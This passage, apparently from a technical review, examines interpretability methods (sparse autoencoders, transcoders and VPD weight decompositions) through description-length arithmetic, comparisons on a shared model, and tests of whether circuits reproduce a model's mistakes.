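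The formula also leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by noting that, with enough data, the dictionary's share per token approaches zero. That is reasonable for this SAE, whose decoder has about 19 million numbers. At 7 bits each, they take 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But a dictionary with one entry for each of those billion tokens would need only 30 bits per token to identify an entry, compared with the SAE's 1,405. It is ruled out only if the formula also counts the 5,376 bits per token needed to store the dictionary.

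The comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this "slightly unfair", but it may account for most of the saving. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code can reproduce 768 numbers with 7% of their variance missing using at most

768 · ½ · log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,470 bits

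This figure is almost the same as the SAE's. Both are upper bounds, so they do not show which code is shorter, but they suggest that the SAE's advantage over the raw vector comes largely from the error it is allowed.

The same arithmetic can test whether a larger dictionary shortens the total description. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, increasing the number of latents from 131,000 to 16.8 million, with 128 active, reduces the unexplained variance from 0.34 to 0.23. Identifying each active latent then takes 24 bits instead of 17, which adds 896 bits per token. The lower error saves roughly ½ · log₂(0.34/0.23), or 0.28 bits, for each entry of the activation vector. The larger dictionary therefore shortens the total only if the vector has more than about 3,200 entries, and this threshold excludes the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself,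 which is 128 times as large. OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-4's vectors.

### The size that description length favours

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They fixed the allowed squared error at 0.015 and trained SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels to reach it. They then rounded the latent activations as coarsely as the error allowed, to about 5 bits each, and calculated each SAE's code length from how often each latent took each value. This calculation is more exact than the upper bound above because it gives common values shorter codes.

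Narrow SAEs had many active latents, which looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs had few active latents, but these looked like whole digits from the training data. The shortest code came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Choosing the sparsest SAE would have meant choosing a very wide one instead.

These lengths again exclude the dictionary, and the omission matters more here because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Spread over those images, a dictionary of 1,000 latents covering 784 pixels at 5 bits per number would add about 65 bits per image. Including it would lower the best width. The experiment used images, so it does not show that the same procedure would find natural parts in a language model's activations.

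A short code can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, under which a person must be able to understand each latent separately and then combine the explanations. In their calculations, the sender encodes each latent separately, and the total description length is the sum of the individual lengths.

This requirement is also what lets description length penalise feature splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents that never activate together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The table shows the cost of indicating which latents are active, with

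H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits for a latent that is active with probability p.

| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so a sparsity penalty always encourages it. But splitting shortens the description only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a latent for the combination. In the first row, where A and B are independent, two latents give a slightly shorter description. The difference in length depends on encoding each latent separately. A code that exploited every correlation between latents would be equally long for both dictionaries, because they convey the same information.

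A hierarchy of latents can also have a shorter description length even though it is less sparse. Suppose half of all tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" have an L0 of 0.5 and take 2 · H(0.25), or 1.62 bits, to transmit. If the sender instead transmits "animal" first and "bird" only when "animal" is active, L0 rises to 0.75 but the total falls to 1.5 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as a reason to build SAEs with tree-shaped dictionaries. Their method only selects among finished SAEs, so it requires training many of them. They suggest adding the code length to the training loss in future work.

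### Description length for weights

Braun and colleagues derived APD's losses from the same principle, using components of the weights instead of latents. Suppose a network has C rank-one components, and stating how much one of them affects the output takes α bits. Listing every component's effect takes Cα bits. Listing only the components that have an effect takes α + log₂ C bits for each. With 1,000 components, five of which have an effect, and α = 8, the full list takes 8,000 bits and the shorter list takes about 90.

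Two components that always act together can share an index, which saves log₂ C bits each time they are in use. Braun and colleagues therefore allow components of higher rank and charge for the rank. The cost on one input is

Σ (log₂ C + α · rank)

summed over the components in use. The constant α sets the resolution of the decomposition. When α is zero, rank is free and the best decomposition is a single component containing the whole network. As α grows, components become worth merging only if they act together more and more reliably, until all have a rank of one. Training cannot minimise this cost directly because ranks and counts change in jumps, so APD's minimality and simplicity losses stand in for it.

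For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues use nearly the same cost after training, to group subcomponents from different matrices into full components:

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which the model needs any member of group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. They explain the cost by imagining two recipients. One receives explanations for a whole body of text and already has the dictionary, so needs only the index of each group, which takes log₂ k bits. The other receives the explanation of a single token and has no dictionary, so needs the matrices themselves, which take more bits to describe as their rank increases. α sets how much weight the second recipient gets.

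The procedure begins with every subcomponent in its own group and keeps merging pairs. It chooses at random among the few cheapest merges, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping. Suppose the model needs two subcomponents equally often, and c is the probability that it needs the second when it needs the first. Merging them shortens the description if

α < [c/(1 − c)] · ½ log₂ k

With 10,000 groups, a pair with c = 0.5 should merge if α is below about 6.6, and a pair with c = 0.9 if α is below about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. Their method considers only subcomponents that the model needs at the same token, so it would miss a mechanism whose query part acts on one word and key part on another. Most subcomponents were interpretable on their own, and the researchers rarely used the groups.

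### Why frequent parts cost more

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a description-length argument for VPD's frequency penalty, the loss term that discourages one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. The argument is about how precisely someone has to store a subcomponent's numbers. With b bits per number, the rounding error is roughly proportional to 2^(−b). Assume that this error has no effect on tokens where the model does not need the subcomponent, and that on each of the n tokens where it does, the damage is proportional to the error raised to some power m. The total damage is then

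a · n · 2^(−mb)

for some constant a. Keeping this below a fixed limit requires

b > (1/m) log₂ n + constant

For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so m is normally 2. A subcomponent that the model needs four times as often then requires one more bit per number. If each token's explanation includes the numbers of every subcomponent needed for that token, a subcomponent needed for n tokens has its numbers included n times, and the frequency-dependent part of the total is proportional to n log₂ n. The penalty has this form, except that it adds 1 inside the logarithm and replaces n with a smooth substitute.

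The argument depends on sending the numbers again for each token. If the sender transmits the dictionary only once, the result reverses. Ignoring the constant, one subcomponent needed on 500 tokens takes ½ log₂ 500, or about 4.5 bits per number, while two needed on 250 tokens each take about 4.0, or 8.0 in total. Keeping the subcomponent whole then takes fewer bits, even if it does two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

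### Counting the 2026 decomposition

The VPD decomposition needs an average of 205 of its 9,972 subcomponents at each token. The number of possible sets of that size is "9,972 choose 205", so identifying one takes

log₂ C(9,972, 205) ≈ 1,440 bits

Listing the 205 indices in order would take about 2,720 bits, but the order carries no information. These figures and the totals below are calculated from the paper's published dimensions and do not appear in the paper. The 1,440-bit figure treats each subcomponent as either needed or not needed, and assumes that all sets of 205 are equally likely. A code that used how often the model needs each subcomponent would be shorter.

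The remaining error adds very few bits by comparison. A model that gives the next token a probability of p lets a sender encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so cross-entropy loss is already a description length, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Keeping only the needed subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23 nats, or 0.33 bits per token. Even giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would add only about 11.7 bits per token to the original model's loss. Simply minimising the sum of the explanation's length and the error's length would therefore select an explanation with no parts. The principle can be useful here only with a limit on the error, so that it selects the shortest explanation that is accurate enough.

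The dictionary is much larger. A subcomponent of an attention matrix consists of 1,536 numbers and one of an MLP matrix consists of 3,840.

| Object | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|
| Original weights that VPD decomposes | 28 million |
| All 38,912 subcomponents at the start of training | 121 million |
| The 9,972 subcomponents still in use at the end | 15 to 38 million |
| Network that predicts causal importance | 540 million |

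The range in the third row covers every possible mix of attention and MLP subcomponents. If the mix is the same as at the start, the total is about 31 million, so the dictionary in use is roughly as long as the weights it describes. VPD therefore gives a shorter description at each token, but not of the model as a whole. The 205 subcomponents needed at each token contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, about 1 to 3% as many as the decomposed weights.

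### Whether to count the importance network

The network that predicts causal importance has about 19 times as many weights as the matrices it helps to explain. Its input layer has 57 million weights, its eight transformer layers have 403 million, and its output layer has 80 million. The explanation would be far longer than the model if it included this network.

The argument for leaving the network out is that it finds the explanation but isn't part of it. Ayonrinde and colleagues count an SAE's decoder and latent activations but not its encoder, because the friend never needs it. Similarly, someone who receives the list of 205 subcomponents can run the model with only those parts and check the result. Causal importance is defined by what happens when parts are removed, so a slow search could in principle produce the lists without any network. Bushnaq and colleagues used such a search to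 find the subcomponents behind single predictions.

The number of weights is a poor measure of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* warns that even small weights can "smuggle" information through their later decimal places. A large number of weights may also contain very little information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes an alternative, prequential coding, in which a learner encodes each piece of data using what it has learned from the earlier pieces. The encoding does not include the model, so the model's size does not count toward the description length. Applying this method to the importance lists would measure how predictable the lists are instead of how large a network Bushnaq and colleagues chose.

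The network arguably belongs in the description length because the dictionary doesn't determine which parts apply to a new sentence. Without a rule for choosing parts, the explanation is incomplete, and that rule could contain much of the complexity that the dictionary appears to have removed. VPD's adversarial training makes it harder to encode an answer in the choice of parts, but it doesn't make the rule simple. Even the network's 540 million weights are not the whole rule, because the network needs the original model's activations as input.

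The right count depends on what the explanation is for. The list of parts is enough to explain a prediction the model has already made, so the network can be left out of the count. But a person who wants to predict what the model will do on new text without running it also needs the rule for which parts each token needs, and the length of that rule should count. Someone could shorten the rule by replacing the network with the subcomponents' written labels and using those to predict which parts each token needs, then measure how much the loss rises. Gao and colleagues' test with token patterns did something similar for SAE latents.

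### Short descriptions of the wrong thing

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that even a perfect count of the bits in a list of weights would not measure how complicated the computation is. They call the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy measure" and say that no principled, general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity exists. SAEs are designed to produce short descriptions of activations, and VPD short descriptions of the weights in use, but the goal is a short description of what the network does with them.

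The proxy fails in one theoretical construction, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide and uses only one circuit at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same input or output neurons, so each group sums to a rank-one matrix and is no more complex by rank than a single circuit. The frequency penalty addresses this failure, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect there may be others. The list of parts also omits how they combine at the model's nonlinearities, and 205 parts form 20,910 pairs that could interact.

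Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to include what such counts leave out. They divide the length of an explanation into the wiring between parts, the content of each part, and the translation of the parts into terms a person understands. Splitting a part in two may simplify the content but adds wiring. Their parsimony criterion accepts a new decomposition only if it saves at least as many bits on wiring and content as it adds in translation. A decomposition that saves 1,000 bits on wiring and content but adds 1,500 bits of translation would fail.

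The first two quantities depend only on the model, so a computer can minimise them. The third depends on what the reader knows and wants to find out, and Gauderis and colleagues cite the lack of a universal metric as a major obstacle to evaluating explanations automatically. They prove that compression always improves an explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that people find easier to interpret. The remaining problem is to find such a code. They suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical parts, roughly as existing methods already do, but report no experiments.

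Mathematics also offers little guidance on how long an explanation has to be. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that, for any function of d inputs whose output changes at a limited rate, some network can approximate it to within an error δ with a description whose length grows roughly as (1/δ)^d. With ten inputs, halving the error could multiply that length by about 1,000. But this is only an upper bound, and a function with more structure may have a far shorter description. The bound therefore cannot show whether a language model's residue is irreducible.

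Standard description length also ignores how hard a description is to use. A few lines of code can define a calculation that no person could follow, but this measure still counts them as a short explanation. Gauderis and colleagues point to epiplexity, a measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2026, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

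## The methods compared on the same model

Most loss figures for different methods come from different models, so they cannot show which method leaves the least unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues compared methods directly by training per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the four-layer model they had decomposed with VPD.

The researchers compared their own method, VPD, with its rivals on only one small model. They trained VPD on about 13 billion tokens, but each transcoder run on only 500 million. They also tuned VPD's settings throughout the project, but used the same learning rate for every transcoder run. Longer training or better tuning might have helped the transcoders.

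### Loss at equal sparsity

The transcoders used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens. Each token has k active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more than a simple one. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with k set to 8, 16, 32 or 64, replaced all four MLPs at once, and measured how much the loss increased.

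The methods split the model into different kinds of parts, so the researchers counted active parts in three ways. The table shows each count for 16 active parts per module, where a module is one layer of a transcoder or one weight matrix in VPD. The figures are calculated from the model's dimensions and averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Parts per module | Parts contributing to one MLP's output | Numbers in the active parts, per MLP |
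|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 16 | 16 | 25,000 |
| CLT | 16 | 40 | 43,000 |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 123,000 |

The simplest of the three sparsity counts favours VPD, which splits two matrices in each MLP, and CLTs, whose latents write to several layers. Counting the numbers inside each part favours per-layer transcoders. On all three counts, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder at equal sparsity.

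None of the counts includes the network that predicts VPD's causal importances. A transcoder latent needs no such network, because its read direction determines when it is active. The last count includes that direction, so it covers how transcoders select their active parts but omits how VPD does.

The methods' different training objectives are a bigger problem. These transcoders were trained to reproduce each MLP's output, while VPD was trained to preserve the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues had already shown that training on the model's output could more than halve an SAE's loss increase, so VPD's lead might have come from its objective rather than its parts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to minimize the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, as in VPD.

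### Three ways to test a replacement

With several MLPs replaced, the researchers had to decide what each transcoder would read. They used three protocols.

- **Error-propagating:** each transcoder reads the residual stream of the modified model, including the errors of earlier transcoders.
- **Clean-input:** each transcoder reads the residual stream that the original model would have had at that point.
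- **Single-layer:** the researchers replace one MLP at a time and average the results over the layers.

A transcoder that copied its MLP perfectly would do about equally well in all three protocols, while one that had learned to offset other transcoders' errors would do well only in the protocol used to train it.

Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 4. The first MLP adds all of its input, giving 8, and the second adds half of its input, giving 12. The first transcoder is inaccurate and adds only 2. The table shows the final number for two possible versions of the second transcoder.

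| Protocol | Adds half of what it reads | Adds all of what it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 9 | 12 |
| Clean-input | 10 | 14 |
| Single-layer, second MLP only | 12 | 16 |

The correct result is 12. End-to-end training with errors propagating would favour the transcoder that adds everything it reads, because that exactly offsets the first transcoder's shortfall, even though only the other version does what the second MLP does.

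The transcoders in the real model behaved much like the compensating version. The table gives the loss increases for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

| Method and training protocol | Tested in the same protocol | Tested in another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating |
| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
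| Transcoders, single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three protocols | |

A loss increase of 2.9 means the model typically gives the correct token about one-eighteenth of its usual probability. CLTs showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of approximating each MLP. This is direct evidence for the objection that end-to-end training can preserve a model's predictions using different computations from the model's own.

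Unfamiliar inputs could also explain some of the damage, because the transcoders trained on clean inputs never received a residual stream with errors in it during training. Neither did those trained one layer at a time, yet inserting all four of them increased the loss by only 0.56 to 0.99. The main difference is that the clean-input transcoders were trained together. Their inputs did not contain one another's errors, but the clean activations largely determine those errors, so each transcoder could still learn to offset them.

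VPD no longer had the lowest loss once the objectives matched. With clean inputs, its loss increase was about 0.42, while transcoders trained for that protocol reached 0.23 with 16 active latents. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since a method that compensates for a particular pattern of errors will do better when that pattern occurs. In the example with single numbers, the faithful transcoder also does worse when errors propagate.

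They give two reasons for VPD's stability. First, its parts are pieces of the original weights and use the original nonlinearities, so a VPD reconstruction is a subset of the MLP's computation rather than a new function that imitates it. Second, training masks random subsets of subcomponents in random subsets of the matrices, which covers patterns similar to those in both the clean-input and the error-propagating protocols.

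VPD's stability is harder to interpret because VPD was trained on a mixture of protocols, while each transcoder was trained on only one. Transcoders trained on a mixture might also have been stable. Without that control, the experiment cannot show whether VPD's stability comes from using pieces of the weights, from varied training, or from both.

VPD's score in the single-layer protocol is also puzzling. Errors normally add up, so replacing one MLP with an imperfect copy should do less damage than replacing all four. With transcoders, replacing all four increased the loss four or five times as much as replacing one. But replacing one MLP with its VPD version apparently did nearly as much damage as replacing all four, and about twice as much as using a transcoder trained for the purpose. VPD's similar scores in all three protocols are therefore not purely a sign of faithfulness.

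These figures are not comparable with the loss increase of 0.23 for the whole-model decomposition. That increase is smaller even though the decomposition covers the attention matrices as well as the MLPs, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not explain why.

The matched tests suggest that switching from latents to pieces of the weights does not by itself reduce the loss much. VPD's advantage was that its loss increase stayed about the same when the conditions changed. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the LessWrong announcement of the work, fairly summarizes this mixed result by describing VPD as comparing "somewhat favourably" with transcoders.

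### More capacity and feature splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how adding capacity affects each method. They trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as the main decomposition, a range of about 19,000 to 156,000. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens, a different criterion from the one that gave 9,972 earlier. They also trained transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and nearly all the latents in both were in use.

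VPD's training discourages splitting by requiring that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. The five-piece split in the earlier pentagon example fails this test, because the output is 2.5 times as large as it should be when an adversary removes only the remainder.

The researchers compared write directions between dictionaries to check whether the larger transcoders were splitting latents or finding new ones. They counted two parts as a match if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one match in the largest. Cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar results.

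The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many subcomponents probably had no match at all and so could not have had two. Even between VPD runs that differed only in their random starting point, the average similarity between a write direction and its closest match was 0.48, just below the cutoff. The constant number of parts in use is better evidence that VPD does not split features. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, including toy networks whose correct parts they knew.

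*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* mentions one apparent exception: the 2025 paper on SPD showed something similar to splitting when the researchers strengthened the importance penalty. They later traced this effect to a mathematical error that allowed causal importances to be negative.

In the capacity experiment, the number of active parts and the quality of the reconstruction stayed about the same at all four sizes, so extra subcomponents did not help VPD. A larger dictionary, by contrast, usually lowers an SAE's error at least slightly. VPD's remaining loss increase must come from something other than too few subcomponents, such as the strength of the sparsity penalty, imperfect training or the model itself.

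### Whether the parts make sense

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare how understandable the parts were. They gave a language model several passages that activated the same part, along with one "intruder" that did not, and asked it to find the intruder. The intruder should be easier to find when the other passages have something in common. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

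VPD's subcomponents got about the same intruder scores as the latents of transcoders trained on each MLP's output when the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, but much worse scores when they included them. The researchers justify the cutoff by pointing out that removing these weakly important subcomponents hardly changes the decomposition's loss. But the average of 205 subcomponents per token includes them, so some of the subcomponents in that count are harder to understand than the scores with the cutoff suggest.

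Transcoders trained on each MLP's output were about as coherent as VPD but increased the loss more. Transcoders trained end to end could match or beat VPD on loss, depending on the protocol, but were less coherent. Coherence was measured by intruder detection, which tests only whether the passages that activate a part have something in common, not whether the part plays the same role in the model's computation each time.

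### Agreement between training runs

If a model has one correct set of parts, a good method should find roughly the same set each time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method from five random starting points. For each part in one run, they found the part in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity of the closest match |
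|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each MLP's output | 0.81 |
| CLTs, trained on each MLP's output | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| CLTs, trained end to end | 0.35 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |

Before training, the VPD directions scored about 0.13 and the whole subcomponents about 0.01, so VPD found some of the same structure each time. Whole subcomponents score lower because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If both directions had a similarity of 0.7, the subcomponents would have a similarity of 0.49.

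End-to-end training seems to explain much of VPD's low agreement. Both kinds of transcoder also agreed less when trained end to end, as did SAEs in Braun and colleagues' tests. Requiring VPD to reproduce every activation would narrow the choice of parts, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not normally do this because VPD would then also reproduce interference that the model does not use.

High agreement between runs does not prove that the parts are right either, because all runs of a method share the same biases, which may lead them to the same wrong parts. The neuron features that recurred in Shabalin and Piotrowski's retrained transcoders suggest that some structure is easier for transcoders to find.

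Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the scores matter because they doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Neural networks may learn well partly because many different weight settings solve the same problem, and many decompositions could likewise be equally simple and faithful. Two runs could then disagree on most of their parts without either being wrong. But a researcher who found a subcomponent in only one run would have little basis for calling it *the* mechanism behind a behaviour.

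### Agreement on the model's mistakes

All these tests average over ordinary text, so none shows whether a decomposition reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this for task-specific circuits. In their main example, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Sara". They checked whether the circuit gave the higher probability to the same name as the model did.

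One circuit came from ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if doing so barely changes the model's output probabilities. The circuit agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 9.3% of those the model got wrong. In the main test set, GPT-2 small was wrong on 0.9% of prompts. At that rate, the circuit would agree with the model about 98% of the time overall. A rule that always gave the right name would agree 99.1% of the time without explaining any of the model's mistakes.

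The errors' rarity accounts for only some of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in the search for a circuit, agreement on errors rose to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell to 91.0%. Another possible explanation is that the model's errors are close calls, which a small disturbance could reverse. To check this, they tested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads, which other researchers had found by hand, on errors and on correct answers that were equally close. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

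The gap did not appear on every task. On a task of completing code documentation, a circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. On some multiple-choice science questions, the gap shrank considerably when the researchers compared errors and correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found circuit had left out. They added 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions, chosen from 3,574 candidates. On new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Similar random additions usually raised agreement on errors to only about 29%.

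Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone. This changed how later heads suppressed the repeated name, and could lead the model to choose that name by mistake. When the researchers swapped in object information from a version of the sentence about a snack, 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors became correct answers. The unexplained errors were therefore not random noise, and most of them had a fairly compact explanation. But adding the parts needed for that explanation more than tripled the size of the circuit, from 26 parts to 89.

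These circuits consist of whole attention heads and the connections between them, so the percentages do not apply to transcoders or VPD. The same test would work for both if agreement were measured separately on the tokens that the original model predicts wrongly. Training on KL divergence, as VPD does, rewards a decomposition for matching the model's mistakes but does not guarantee that it will match them. ACDC also compares its circuits with the model's full output distribution, and its circuit still missed nine out of ten errors.
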